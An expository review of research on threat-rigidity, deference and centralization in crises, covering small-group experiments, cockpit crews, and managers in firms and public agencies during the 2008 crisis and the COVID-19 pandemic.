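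The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew the outcome, and people explaining a famous failure may prefer to blame a frightening boss. To guard against this, Vuori and Huy asked for specific episodes instead of general impressions and found books and private notes from the period that also described fear. When they showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers from the period. Of the 37 who replied in writing, 34 confirmed the main findings, but it is hard to know what the rest of the 331 thought.

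The external threat may explain only part of this. Middle managers feared the chairman long before the iPhone, and Nokia may have filtered its reports for years without much harm because it was making phones it knew how to make. If so, the filtering began before the threat, which made it more harmful and probably increased it by adding to the pressure on middle managers.

Vuori and Huy expect people to report problems more honestly where mistakes have immediate consequences, as on a flight deck. But Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, cite flight records showing that junior crew members sometimes kept valuable information from the captain in emergencies. In their own experiment, however, stress made people of both higher and lower rank more willing to accept a partner's input.

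### A new leader as a threat

Some threats to an organization's managers, such as the arrival of a new leader, have a specific date. Pieters, Wynen and Kleizen (2024), in *CEO Turnover and Openness of Decision-making Processes in the Post-succession Phase*, combined a survey of managers in US federal agencies with a database of leadership changes. They hypothesized that a change of leader threatens both the managers and the newcomer, and that the agency responds by centralizing strategic decisions and restricting the flow of information. This response would lead to worse decisions and public services.

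Leadership changes are useful for testing the hypothesis because they also happen in organizations that can't go bankrupt, and because researchers can compare agencies that recently changed leaders with others that didn't. But it is hard to isolate threat as the cause. A new agency head knows few of the staff and may hear less from them for some months even if nobody feels threatened. Pieters and colleagues describe earlier research in which performance dipped after a succession while the leader and the organization adjusted to each other. Agencies in trouble may also be more likely to replace their leaders, so the trouble could have restricted information before the new leader arrived. Managers might give the same answers about openness in all these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how openly the agency made decisions before the change and whether its managers felt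 threatened afterward.

### When ignoring information is sensible

Someone short of time has to ignore some information, though much of this research treats doing so as a fault. If the water company's director has ten minutes to choose among five emergency suppliers, she could study two of them for five minutes each, or check only how soon each of the five can deliver. The second method uses less information about each supplier and will often lead to a better choice. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that simple rules of this kind can do better than thorough ones under time pressure.

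Groups may benefit from haste too. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) describes an unexpected result from Kelly and Karau (1999), in which hurried groups solved a hidden profile better than groups with ample time. To clarify when haste helps and when it hurts, Bowman had groups of three choose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs under high or low time pressure. Kelly and Karau's result counts against the assumption that pressure always makes groups neglect what their members know. It isn't direct evidence about threat, since a group can be in a hurry without facing any loss.

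The overload model supports the objection more strongly, because in that model ignoring messages saves the organization. Whether this is safe depends on what subordinates do when they get no answer. Hubbard and colleagues compare two rules. Under command-by-permission, a subordinate asks for approval and waits, so if headquarters ignores the request, nothing happens and the organization becomes more rigid and passive. Under command-by-negation, the subordinate goes ahead unless a superior objects, so the work continues. They also cite an old experiment in which operators on a simulated air-intercept task performed better working independently than in an arrangement that encouraged them to interact.

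De Wit's experiments can't settle whether ignoring other people's information is generally a mistake, because the students' first answer was always wrong and anyone who kept it was bound to fail. De Wit acknowledges that the threatened students might have done better than the others if the first answer had been right.

The objection is convincing when decision-makers choose what to leave out and can change their minds. The director who looked only at delivery times knows she hasn't checked the suppliers' prices, and she can check them tomorrow. The objection is weaker when her staff discard whatever contradicts her, because she may not know there was anything to check. It doesn't apply to withholding bad news, because that saves the people at the top no time. Nokia's executives could have read every report they received and still believed the next phone was two months away.

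## Who gains influence in small groups under threat

Threat did not concentrate influence in the groups that played the Tycoon Game. Some other small-group experiments have found that it does, and others that it makes both leaders and members easier to persuade. The findings differ partly because researchers use "centralization" for several different changes.

Suppose a storm catches six hikers on a ridge. One is the leader, and another, Tom, grew up in the valley below. The leader may stop asking for opinions and order everyone down the north side. She may ask which way to go, and the other five may all tell her to decide. Or everyone, including the leader, may ask Tom for the way down.

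In all three cases one person chooses the route. Hikers who obey an order may still think the south side is safer, so the leader controls their actions but not their judgement. Hikers who tell her to choose defer to her by giving up their own judgement, although she has no more formal authority than she had that morning. If they all follow Tom, control has constricted because fewer people are deciding, but it hasn't centralized because the decision hasn't moved up to the leader.

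Surveying the hikers about who had the most influence would not show whether the leader took control or the others gave it to her. The two cases need different remedies, because telling a leader to consult more won't help much if the people she consults defer to her.

Often, one member takes control and the others hand it over. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) argue in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that a powerful leader's dominance harms a team's performance only if the other members go along with it. In three studies, the harm appeared only when the leader held a formal leadership position. Members can also refuse to go along. According to a summary by RSM, a business school in Rotterdam, Lisanne van Bunderen's doctoral research found that threat can start a power struggle in a team of individualists, and that having no hierarchy is one way to prevent it.

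### Tear gas and checkerboards

Driskell and Salas designed their 1991 experiment to test two competing predictions. One was that stress centralizes authority, so junior members would accept more input from their leader and the leader would accept less from them. The other was that stress makes everyone more receptive, so both would accept more input from each other.

The subjects were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each sat alone and met a partner over what appeared to be closed-circuit television but was a videotape. Some students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and the others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

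The experimenters put some of the students under stress in two ways. They told them that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a training drill that Navy students knew and disliked. Warning signs and exhaust vents made this believable, although no gas ever came. The experimenters also told these students that only their own final score would count as the team's score.

The task consisted of 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns. The student chose the pattern that seemed to contain more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The patterns gave him no real basis for choosing, and on most slides the experimenters made the partner disagree. The measure, P(s), is the share of those disagreements in which the student kept his first answer. A student who kept 12 of 20 answers would score .60. A lower score means he accepted more influence.

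| Student's rank compared with partner's | No stress | Stress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | .570 | .411 | −.159 |
| Higher | .733 | .595 | −.138 |

The junior students behaved as the centralization account predicts, but the senior students did the opposite, becoming more willing under stress to take a seaman's answer over their own. Reliance on their own answers fell slightly more among the juniors, but this is very weak evidence that stress affected the two ranks differently. If stress affected both equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in five.

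Carelessness under stress cannot alone explain the junior students' score. If the students had started answering at random, both scores would have moved toward .50. The senior students' score did, but the junior students' score fell past .50 to .411, so they were siding with the lieutenant more often than with themselves.

The students never had to settle a disagreement, because each recorded his own final answer. A rough calculation shows what might have happened if they had. Suppose a senior and a junior disagree, and each yields at the rate found in the experiment, independently of the other. Without stress, exactly one yields 47% of the time, and the senior prevails in 67% of those cases. Under stress, those figures are 52% and 68%. The other outcomes change more, with both standing firm 24% of the time instead of 42%, and each adopting the other's answer 24% of the time instead of 11%.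 So people can become much more deferential with almost no shift of power toward the senior person.

Driskell and Salas offer two explanations. People may want to check their judgement against someone else's when mistakes matter more and they have no objective standard. They may also want to share the responsibility. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every stressed student both expected the gas and carried sole responsibility for the score. That sole responsibility is unusual, since in most organizations a threat doesn't make the most junior person answerable for the result.

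Rank may also have mattered because the students took it as a sign of ability. They rated the lieutenant as more capable than the seaman, although they knew almost nothing about either except rank. A junior student who sided with the lieutenant might have been obeying the hierarchy or reasonably guessing that the lieutenant was better at the task.

The result applies most directly to pairs of people who never meet and face a question with no right answer. Driskell and Salas suggest that the leader of a larger group may centralize and rely on a few trusted subordinates, whereas each member of a pair can turn only to the other for advice. They also point out that doing well on the slides would not have kept the gas away, whereas a flight crew ends an emergency by handling it well.

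Much of the earlier evidence for centralization shows only how members responded to their leaders. Driskell and Salas cite a 1958 experiment in which Robert Hamblin found that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily during a crisis. This result fits both predictions because it doesn't show whether the leader also listened more. E. Paul Torrance observed both leaders and members in military teams and saw much the same pattern as in the Navy experiment. Under stress, members deferred more to the leader, and leaders felt a greater need to seek the members' judgement.

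### When the expert is incompetent

In the Navy experiment, rank was almost the only clue to who might be right. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, separated rank from knowledge by forming 40 teams of three, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent.

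The expert's competence affected who had influence in these teams, which would not be expected if a crisis simply pushed influence up the hierarchy. The leader seems to have been more of a fallback for the team. But the comparison is between good and bad experts, so it can't show how much the crisis itself shifted influence. A team with nothing at stake might also listen to a competent expert and ignore an incompetent one.

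The teams were likely to reach the correct choice regardless of who had the most influence. Xue takes this as a challenge to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, because it suggests that groups can adapt to a crisis. It might also mean that the right answer was fairly easy to recognize once somebody had proposed it. If so, the teams would have found it easy to spot an incompetent expert. That is much harder when nobody knows the answer until later, as with the hikers, who won't know whether Tom was right until they reach the bottom.

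*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, by Coll, Bain and colleagues, found that accurate feedback on performance made people better at identifying expertise. But giving the worst performer power over the decision led to bad outcomes only in groups that had already received feedback. People who knew that power and ability were mismatched also thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success. This research is about misplaced power rather than threat, but it suggests that a group in a crisis may be worse off knowing who its expert is if it can't let that person decide.

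### First officers who did not take over

Airliners carry at least two pilots partly so that one can correct the other's mistakes. In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, Foushee describes a simulator study that Harper, Kidera and Cullen ran at a major airline in 1971. In poor weather and visibility, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point during the final approach. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take control.

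These captains had stopped exercising control, but some of the first officers still did not take over. This makes the study unusually clear evidence of deference rather than of captains tightening control, although a first officer may also have been slow to notice that anything was wrong. Foushee gives a real example from 1979, in which a commuter aircraft crashed after the captain apparently became incapacitated. The captain was a gruff company vice president, and the first officer was a recent hire still on probation.

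Some captains do reject what they hear. In a confidential report to a US aviation safety database, a copilot described repeatedly reminding a captain of a speed restriction. The captain replied, "I'll do what I want." Air traffic control then told the crew that they had almost collided with another aircraft. The captain ignored the next instruction too, and when the copilot pointed this out, the captain told the copilot to look out the window. Centralization predicts that leaders will behave this way, but Driskell and Salas did not find that they did. Pilots send in such reports because something has gone wrong, so the database can't show how common these captains are or whether they listen better on uneventful flights.

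Another copilot reported holding back on a flight with an entirely approachable captain and no emergency. The aircraft was climbing through its assigned altitude, and the copilot mentioned it too quietly for the captain to hear, which could have caused an emergency. The copilot blamed a bad habit, common among copilots, of double-checking everything before speaking to the captain.

*Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) analyzed 841 accidents and safety-critical incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. In 72.2% of them, the aircraft was airworthy and the crew faced no emergency beforehand. Significantly more of these events happened with the captain flying and the first officer monitoring than with the roles reversed, even though pilots usually take turns flying.

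Deference is one likely reason, because a first officer who is monitoring has to correct a superior. But a captain who is flying must also command the flight, and may be overloaded. Captains also decide who flies, so they may take more of the difficult flights. An earlier review by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reported by Becker and Ayton, gives deference somewhat more support. The captain was flying in 30 of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990, and in 31 of the 37 a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors.

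Becker and Ayton also describe a simulator study by Behrend and Dehais (2020) that comes closer to isolating rank. It tested whether 62 commercial pilots would abandon a landing in a tailwind, and about half did. Rank made no significant difference among pilots who were flying, but among those who were monitoring, captains called off the landing significantly more often than first officers. First officers therefore seem to have judged the danger much as captains did, but were less willing to act on it when someone else was flying.

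People can defer to a superior who has not yet expressed an opinion. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) asked student pilots near the end of their training whether to continue or abandon landings at four levels of risk. The students decided first alone and then with a captain who almost always chose to land. In moderately risky situations, the captain's presence made the students take more risk even before they knew the captain's decision. In highly risky situations, they took more risk after the captain had decided to land, and this tendency was stronger in students who saw the captain as having more authority.

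According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the study had only 17 students, and the captain, an Airbus A380 pilot, greeted them in uniform to make the difference in status obvious. The order of the two conditions is a weakness, since students might have grown bolder with practice. Deference also can't explain why some students insisted on landing in extremely risky situations after the captain had called for another attempt.

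The cockpit evidence shows that deference is common and can be fatal, but it is much weaker evidence on whether threat increases deference. The 1971 study had no comparison in which the captain became incapacitated with nothing at stake, and such a case is hard to imagine. The Navy experiment, though very artificial, is better evidence on the effect of stress itself.

Airlines began training crews in teamwork in the early 1980s, partly to make junior pilots more assertive and captains less authoritarian. But Becker and Ayton found that the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. Driskell and Salas had warned that training only the junior person may do little. They cite a study in which assertiveness training made lower-status people participate somewhat more, but their higher-status partners responded with considerable hostility. Some airlines have changed the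 roles instead. One major European carrier had the first officer fly the descent and approach while the captain monitored, an arrangement in which correcting a mistake takes much less courage.

### A chamber with less oxygen

Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989), in *To centralize or not to centralize*, studied how uncertainty and threat affect a group's structure and performance. The psychologist Wim Kamphuis cites this work as earlier evidence that threat constricts control. Separating uncertainty from threat is useful because only uncertainty gives a leader a reason to ask others for the answer. The students in the Navy experiment were highly uncertain, which may have helped make them receptive.

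Kamphuis (2010) objects in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* that simple tasks, such as judging which pattern contains more white, don't require team members to depend on one another. He designed a more demanding task in which three civilians planned the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led the operation. Each had information the others lacked, and they communicated by email while reports of snipers, snow and broken-down vehicles kept arriving.

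Of the 26 teams, 13 worked under threat. They sat in a climatic chamber and believed they were in a study of teamwork at high altitude, in which the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 meters. The oxygen level never changed, but a physician told them that such a drop could cause headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting.

Participants reported in questionnaires that leaders exerted more control in the threatened teams, by 1.17 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average threatened team rated its leader as more controlling than about 88% of the other teams did. Leaders of threatened teams were also less participative, by 0.76 standard deviations. Emails showed that members of these teams deliberated less, by 1.05 standard deviations. Their plans contained far more errors, by 2.06 standard deviations.

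This is the best experimental support for constriction of control in small groups. The questionnaire answers might reflect the mood in the chamber, but mood less easily explains the emails and the errors. With only 13 teams in each condition, the true effects could be considerably smaller than those measured. The result for participative leadership is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

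It is also unclear whether the leaders took control or were left with it. If two frightened members stop offering suggestions, the leader has to give more instructions, and everyone may then describe the leader as controlling. A researcher could tell which happened by checking whether the suggestions stopped before or after the instructions increased.

Kamphuis also gives an example of a lower level of command tightening its control. In Iraq, a company's command mistook a large ambush for a small one and ordered its quick-reaction force to drive straight into it. The company command also turned down valuable help from the battalion above it. Kamphuis attributes this to a drive to stay in control. On an organization chart, this would look like resistance to centralization, even though the company command was making alone a decision it should have shared.

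In a second experiment, 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets planned an evacuation under high or low threat. Some teams first received training in who was responsible for what and how to combine their separate knowledge. Threat weakened coordination, mutual monitoring and awareness of who knew what, but only in the untrained teams.

This may help explain when a group turns to its expert. If threat makes people lose track of who knows what, they can't easily follow the most knowledgeable person and may have only rank to go by. Xue's teams each had one designated expert, so members had little to keep track of. Kamphuis's teams had three members with different kinds of knowledge, and none of them could have been the expert on the whole plan.

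### Hearing advice and asking for it

Under stress, the senior students in the Navy experiment listened more, while the leaders in Kamphuis's chamber experiment became more controlling. Group size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Kamphuis's teams had three members, only one more than a pair. That also weakens the suggestion that leaders centralize only in larger groups.

A more likely explanation is the time and effort it takes to get an opinion. In the Navy experiment, the student saw his partner's answer whether or not he wanted it, and only had to decide how much weight to give it. In the evacuation task, a leader who wanted advice had to write to somebody and wait for a reply while new reports came in. Leaders under threat may give more weight to advice they already have but be less willing to spend time asking for more. Torrance's observations count against this, because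 the leaders of those military teams did ask for advice. An experiment could test the idea by giving all teams the same task, with advice provided automatically to half of them and only on request to the rest.

The evidence about members is more consistent. Under stress, they tend to defer to someone they believe is more capable, and without better information they often judge capability by rank. This supports increased deference more strongly than it supports leaders seizing control. Members could also defer to an outside consultant, or perhaps an AI system, if they thought it knew more than they did. Deference is hard to detect from records, because a leader whose subordinates have all stopped disagreeing can make every decision without any change in formal authority.

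## Whether firms and governments centralize in a crisis

An experimenter can watch three people plan an evacuation and see who defers to whom. A company or ministry makes too many decisions to observe this way, so researchers look for signs of centralization in rules, surveys and ratings of managers. They have measured at least three things: who has the formal right to decide, whom the decision-maker consults, and how managers treat their staff.

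Suppose a bus company with six depots, where each depot manager can cancel routes, runs short of fuel. Formal decision rights change if head office rules that only the operations director may cancel routes. Consultation changes if a depot manager keeps the right to cancel routes but stops asking her drivers which ones passengers could do without. Only her style changes if she still asks the drivers and cancels the same routes, but demands hourly reports and checks that everyone follows her instructions exactly. Researchers call this style directive leadership.

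These measures can move in opposite directions. The operations director might take over the right to cancel routes but phone all six depots before every decision, so the company consults more people than it did before centralizing. A depot manager who has lost the right to decide might become more directive, because most of her job is now passing on head office's orders. The largest surveys of managers have measured style, but the 1981 hypothesis is about influence over decisions, which formal rights and consultation reflect more directly.

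### Directive leadership in the first lockdown

*The pandemic that shocked managers across the world* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings that the consulting firm Korn Ferry collected before its management training programs. Between January 2019 and December 2020, subordinates rated almost 27,000 managers in 633 organizations across 48 countries, with about five people rating each manager. The score for directive leadership is the average rating, from 1 to 6, on five statements. These cover whether the manager requires detailed updates, expects people to carry out instructions immediately, quickly corrects anyone who deviates, and closely watches what employees are doing.

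The main comparison is between managers rated from March to May 2020, when many countries were in their first lockdown, and managers rated earlier. Directive leadership scores were 0.094 to 0.097 points higher in the lockdown, depending on which other characteristics the researchers controlled for. This is about an eighth of the scores' standard deviation of 0.745. For a manager rated by five subordinates on five statements each, that equals two or three of the 25 ratings rising by one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average manager in the lockdown was more directive than about 55% of managers before it.

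The increase is statistically significant but small. In Kamphuis's climatic chamber experiment, threat raised leaders' scores for control about nine times as much, although the questionnaires differed. The ratings may understate the change because subordinates described their experience of a manager in general. Someone who filled in the form in mid-March had seen two weeks of leadership during the pandemic and perhaps years of it before.

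The comparison for the first lockdown includes 14,591 managers in 29 countries, but only 1,734 of them were rated during the lockdown. Almost no manager appears both before and after March 2020, so the study compares different people, mostly in different organizations. Garretsen and colleagues checked that the two groups were similar in age, sex and sector, and left out two organizations that had distorted the mix.

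Even so, few organizations arrange leadership training in the middle of an emergency, and two of the sectors that the pandemic threatened most directly almost disappear from the sample after March 2020. Health care supplied about 2% of the subordinates who gave ratings before that month, but only about a third of 1% in the rest of the year. Hospitality and tourism supplied 97 before and none after.

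### Where the increase was larger

The pandemic reached almost every organization, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Garretsen and colleagues therefore describe the overall increase as an association and place more weight on differences between groups. If the pandemic made managers more directive, the change should be larger where more people died and where managers had more opportunity to fall back on a directive habit. Adding up the published estimates gives these changes for the first lockdown:

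| Managers | Change in directive leadership |
|---|---|
| In the country with the fewest deaths for its population | −0.02 |
| In the country with the most deaths for its population | +0.24 |
| In sectors where few jobs can be done from home | +0.18 |
| In sectors where a moderate share can | +0.18 |
| In sectors where most can | −0.01 |
| At low levels of management | +0.17 |
| At middle levels | +0.05 |
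| At senior levels | +0.06 |

The researchers had predicted these results. They reasoned that managers can't easily supervise people working at home, and that shift supervisors are more practiced than directors at giving specific orders. The differences by deaths and by home working are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on management level is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap that large between low-level and senior managers in somewhat more than one in twenty studies.

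The home-working result also depends on how the study classified sectors. It put technology companies, the largest group (more than 4,000 managers over the two years), among the sectors where few jobs can be done from home. This is reasonable if these companies mostly make computers and chips, but not if they mostly write software.

Garretsen and colleagues regard the differences between groups as evidence that the pandemic caused the change, though they acknowledge that they could not check whether the groups were already diverging. A simpler explanation than threat rigidity would also fit these differences. In the spring of 2020, supervisors in factories and shops had to make their staff keep apart and stay home when sick. A supervisor who checks every hour that people are standing two meters apart will get higher scores for close monitoring and quick correction. Such rules were probably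 strictest where many people were dying, mattered most where staff still came to work, and were enforced by low-level managers. The rules would therefore produce much the same pattern even if no one fell back on habit.

The study also measured participative leadership, in which managers encourage employees to take part in decisions and try to reach consensus. This is a closer measure of consultation. A manager can use both styles, for example by demanding hourly updates while still asking for opinions. In the first lockdown, participative leadership showed no clear change overall, with estimates between −0.033 and −0.038. It fell by about 0.10 in sectors where few people could work from home and hardly changed where most could.

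From March to December as a whole, however, directive leadership showed no significant change, while participative leadership rose by about 0.07. Garretsen and colleagues suggest that the threat had weakened as deaths fell, and that managers had become used to leading from a distance, which requires giving employees more autonomy. They offer this as speculation, because by the summer many working conditions resulted from choices by governments and employers. A directive phase of about three months could still do lasting harm if an organization made its most important choices in those months.

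### After the financial crisis of 2008

The same research group had already found that directive leadership increased after the 2008 financial crisis. *Tightening the leash after a threat* (Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis, 2019) compared ratings from before and after the crisis began for over 20,000 managers in 980 organizations across 36 countries. The increase was larger in manufacturing and in countries with high power distance, where people readily accept large differences in authority. The University of Groningen's summary for general readers, *Leaders did react but didn't change* (2018), describes the managers as stricter, more controlling and less willing to grant autonomy.

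Finding an increase in two very different crises makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. But both studies used the same consulting firm's ratings and compared averages before and after a worldwide shock, so they share most of their weaknesses.

The 2008 result for power distance did not recur in 2020. Power distance made no significant difference in the first lockdown, and from March to December 2020 directive leadership fell in countries with high power distance. This fits poorly with the idea that managers fall back on well-learned behavior. If they do, directive leadership should have increased most where it was already the normal way to lead, in 2020 as well as in 2008.

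Stoker and colleagues treated the financial crisis as a threat to organizations' control, the kind of threat that Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber associated with rigidity. They argued that the crisis was unprecedented and unexpected, so nobody could estimate how likely any outcome was. That classification is debatable, because a manufacturer that lost a third of its orders was losing money as well as control.

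They also cite a contrasting finding about formal decision rights from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that the firms the crisis hit hardest responded by decentralizing more. Both findings can be true. Head office might let a plant manager set her own prices because she knows the local customers, and she might supervise her own staff more closely because sales are falling and she has more to answer for. The firm would have decentralized while its managers became more directive. The two studies used different data, so they can't show that any firm did both.

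### Whether style shows who decides

Definitions of directive leadership often include the leader making decisions. Stoker and colleagues define it as the extent to which a leader makes all the decisions about a group's activities. *Taking the helm in dire straits*, a dissertation from the same university, says directive leaders supervise closely and make relatively many decisions. It calls their behavior in crises a "directive reflex", an attempt to regain lost control.

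But the scale used for 2020 doesn't measure who makes decisions. It originally had a sixth statement, the only one directly about centralization, which said that the manager makes most decisions for the people in the team. Garretsen and colleagues had a good technical reason to drop it, since the full set of statements did not fit together well statistically. The statement's poor fit might mean that managers who watch their staff closely don't always take decisions away from them.

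The figures for different levels of management also cast doubt on whether decisions moved to the top of organizations. If they had, senior managers should have become noticeably more directive toward the people who report to them, but the estimate for senior managers is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the increase was among low-level managers. Some decisions may have moved up one step, from workers to supervisors. But workers would give a supervisor much the same rating whether the additional orders were the supervisor's own or came from head office.

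The two studies are moderately good evidence that managers supervise more closely at the start of a large crisis, but weak evidence that authority moves up the hierarchy.

### The reasons firms give

Bakonyi (2018) asked about authority more directly in *Why do firms centralise their strategic decision-making during crisis?*, interviewing senior managers of six English and seven Hungarian manufacturers. These managers had centralized mainly to become more efficient. Concentrating authority made decisions quicker and communication easier, and it let decision-makers consider the company as a whole. The last reason is easy to understand in a firm that has to shrink. If the bus company must close one of its six depots, no depot manager is likely to propose closing her own.

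These managers accepted that centralizing could make their firms less innovative and flexible, but thought the short-term benefits outweighed this. Bakonyi thinks decentralizing in a crisis is better in the long run, but understands why managers hesitate, because cutting costs centrally brings quick results, while delegating authority in the hope of higher sales is risky and may take much longer to work.

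The interviews suggest that a firm can centralize calmly, after considering the alternatives, to save money. On an organization chart, this would look the same as centralization caused by stress or overload. The two might differ later, because a firm that centralized to cut costs has a reason to delegate again once it has cut them. Bakonyi recommends that companies centralize in recessions and delegate in good times if they can judge the economy better than their competitors.

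However, senior managers have an interest in defending centralization because it gives them more authority. They would probably rather call it efficient than admit that they were frightened. The plant managers who lost authority might have given other reasons.

### Danish municipalities and hospitals

Governments also centralized some decisions during the pandemic. Foged and Houlberg (2026), in *How Stakes Vary and Influence Crisis Decision-Making*, surveyed managers in Danish local government. They argue that the stakes are high in every crisis but vary within it. For example, a municipality's head of elderly care might have feared for residents' lives while the head of parks worried about canceled concerts. Managers in high-stakes policy areas reported that decisions were more centralized and followed fixed principles more closely, with less pragmatic adjustment to circumstances.

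This agrees with Pruitt's older finding that greater danger raised the rank of the State Department official who had to approve a response. But a comparison between managers can't by itself show that the crisis caused the difference, because a municipality may run elderly care more centrally than parks even without a crisis.

Managers who were more active in a central crisis team also reported more centralized decisions. This finding is harder to interpret, because someone who spends the day with the central team sees every decision it makes and may never hear about the ones that care homes make on their own.

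The survey of Danish hospital physicians in *Do public frontline managers involve frontline professionals in managerial decision-making* (2024) suggests the opposite. It distinguishes the level at which an organization makes decisions from the number of people it involves, and measures only the number of people. Its argument is that a manager facing an unfamiliar problem can save time by leaving people out or gain knowledge by involving them. The physician who heads a hospital department often knows less about its daily work than the physicians who do it, so involving them may be worth the delay.

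In early 2021, 169 physicians from 143 departments recalled how far their heads of department had involved physicians in operational and strategic decisions. They reported on the ten weeks before hospitals postponed much of their normal work in mid-March 2020 and on the four weeks after. Operational decisions deal with day-to-day problems, such as how to triple the number of intensive-care places within ten days. Strategic decisions set goals and priorities, such as which patients should come first.

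The physicians also rated, from 0 to 100, how involved their department had been in handling COVID-19. The study compared each physician's answers for the two periods, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people and departments. Physicians' involvement in operational decisions changed by nine percentage points more in a fully involved department than in an uninvolved one.

Across all departments, though, physicians' average involvement in operational decisions hardly changed, going from 2.91 to 2.87 on a five-point scale. Together with the nine-point difference, these averages imply that involvement fell by about six points in departments that had nothing to do with COVID-19 and rose by about three in the most heavily involved ones. The drop may have occurred because there was less to discuss, rather than because anyone shut physicians out. In one orthopedic department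 that the pandemic hardly touched, some physicians took vacations and others turned to research.

Involvement in strategic decisions did not rise or fall steadily with how strongly the pandemic affected a department. An exploratory analysis suggested that it was lowest in moderately affected departments, but a larger sample is needed to confirm this. One explanation in the article is that higher levels took over strategic decisions and left fewer to the departments. On 13 March, the Danish Health Authority had issued broad national guidelines on which treatments hospitals should postpone, but these left much to the departments. Formal control over priorities may therefore have moved to higher levels while the busiest departments consulted their physicians more about daily work.

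The survey has several weaknesses. Physicians had to recall events from a year earlier, though only 22% found this hard. About 40% of respondents were union representatives or alternates, whom a manager may consult because of that role. A department deeply involved in handling COVID-19 was busy but not necessarily under threat, since the hospital was freeing staff and equipment for that work.

### American agencies with bad or unstable reputations

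*Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?* (Boon, Wynen and Verhoest, 2023) covers 34 US federal agencies over 13 years. Rigidity increased when an agency's reputation was getting worse, and also when it was changing turbulently. Rigidity here means a climate with less employee power and involvement, less flexibility and less innovation. This is closer to consultation than to formal decision rights, since an agency can stop involving its employees without changing its rules about who approves decisions.

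Following the same agencies for many years is better than comparing different managers before and after a single shock. It also makes it easier to tell whether criticism leads to rigidity or results from it, although both may happen.

The result for turbulence fits the 1981 hypothesis less neatly than the result for criticism. Turbulent reputations went with more rigidity even when they were neutral or improving. An agency whose reputation is improving erratically faces uncertainty, but it's hard to say what harm threatens it. Boon and colleagues count turbulence itself as a source of threat. It could equally be that unpredictability leads managers to tighten control whether or not they expect harm.

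The American agencies and the busiest Danish hospital departments moved in opposite directions on employee involvement. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that managers consult employees more when employees can help solve the problem and less when managers see them as part of it. A department head facing a new virus needs what the physicians know. The head of an agency under attack in the press may gain little from employees' knowledge and may worry that one of them will cause the next embarrassment.

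### Executives between the region and the wards

An organization can gain control over the levels below it while losing control to the level above. For *Healthcare organizations in crisis context*, Romiti, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 chief executives of Italian public hospitals and local health authorities about the pandemic. The regional governments that appoint these executives took over some of their decisions. One executive said a regional crisis unit centralized the allocation of beds, especially in intensive care.

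The executives meanwhile took on short-term operational decisions that people lower in the organization normally make. One held a briefing every morning in the emergency room, the intensive-care unit and the COVID-19 ward. The executives paid little attention to the rest of the organization, where many services had closed. Romiti and colleagues doubt that "centralization" is the right word for this. They describe executives as having fewer decisions to make at their own level and taking on lower-level ones instead.

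The executives also often bypassed the regular management committees, made up of department heads, and formed crisis units of people who knew what the emergency required, whatever their rank. One such unit had about ten main members. Consultation may have narrowed by number of participants, but the new members probably knew more about the problem than the department heads. Similarly, in the laboratory teams in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, a competent expert could have more influence than the leader.

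The executives made final decisions in three ways. Some decided alone, often citing their training in emergency medicine or long experience running hospitals. One said, "If you truly wanted to lead the organization, you had to centralize decisions." Others worked closely with advisers and sometimes left decisions to the crisis unit. A third group decided together with their clinical and administrative directors. Even those who decided alone relied on others for information, because no one could gather it alone.

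All three models occurred in every type of organization and every region in the study, which counts against the idea that a crisis of a given severity produces a given degree of centralization. Romiti and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the executives' backgrounds and views of leadership. But the interviews took place in 2021 and recorded only the executives' accounts. They also can't show how much each executive had changed, since someone who made decisions alone during the pandemic may always have done so.

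### Decentralization, non-decision and paralysis

In their 1993 *Administration & Society* article *Crisis Decision Making*, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned the belief that governments centralize in a crisis. They found that governments do sometimes concentrate decisions at the top, but that crises also lead to decentralization, non-decision and paralysis.

Suppose a river floods several towns. Under decentralization, mayors and fire chiefs order evacuations themselves, because they can see the water rising and have no time to wait for the capital. In a non-decision, ministers could act but choose not to, perhaps hoping the river will fall. In paralysis, ministers want to act but can't, for instance because each of two ministries believes it is in charge.

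Non-decision and paralysis are easy to mistake for each other, because no orders arrive in either case, and both are easy to mistake for centralization. For example, if the crisis meetings decide nothing, the mayors are running the response, even if the law gives the prime minister full emergency powers and survey data show that only five people attended the meetings.

Leaders can have good reasons not to decide, even without stress or narrowed attention. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) discusses threats that build up slowly and may never become acute. A government that waits loses nothing if the threat passes. If it acts early, it may have to defend an expensive measure that looks unnecessary, and few voters will credit it with preventing a disaster.

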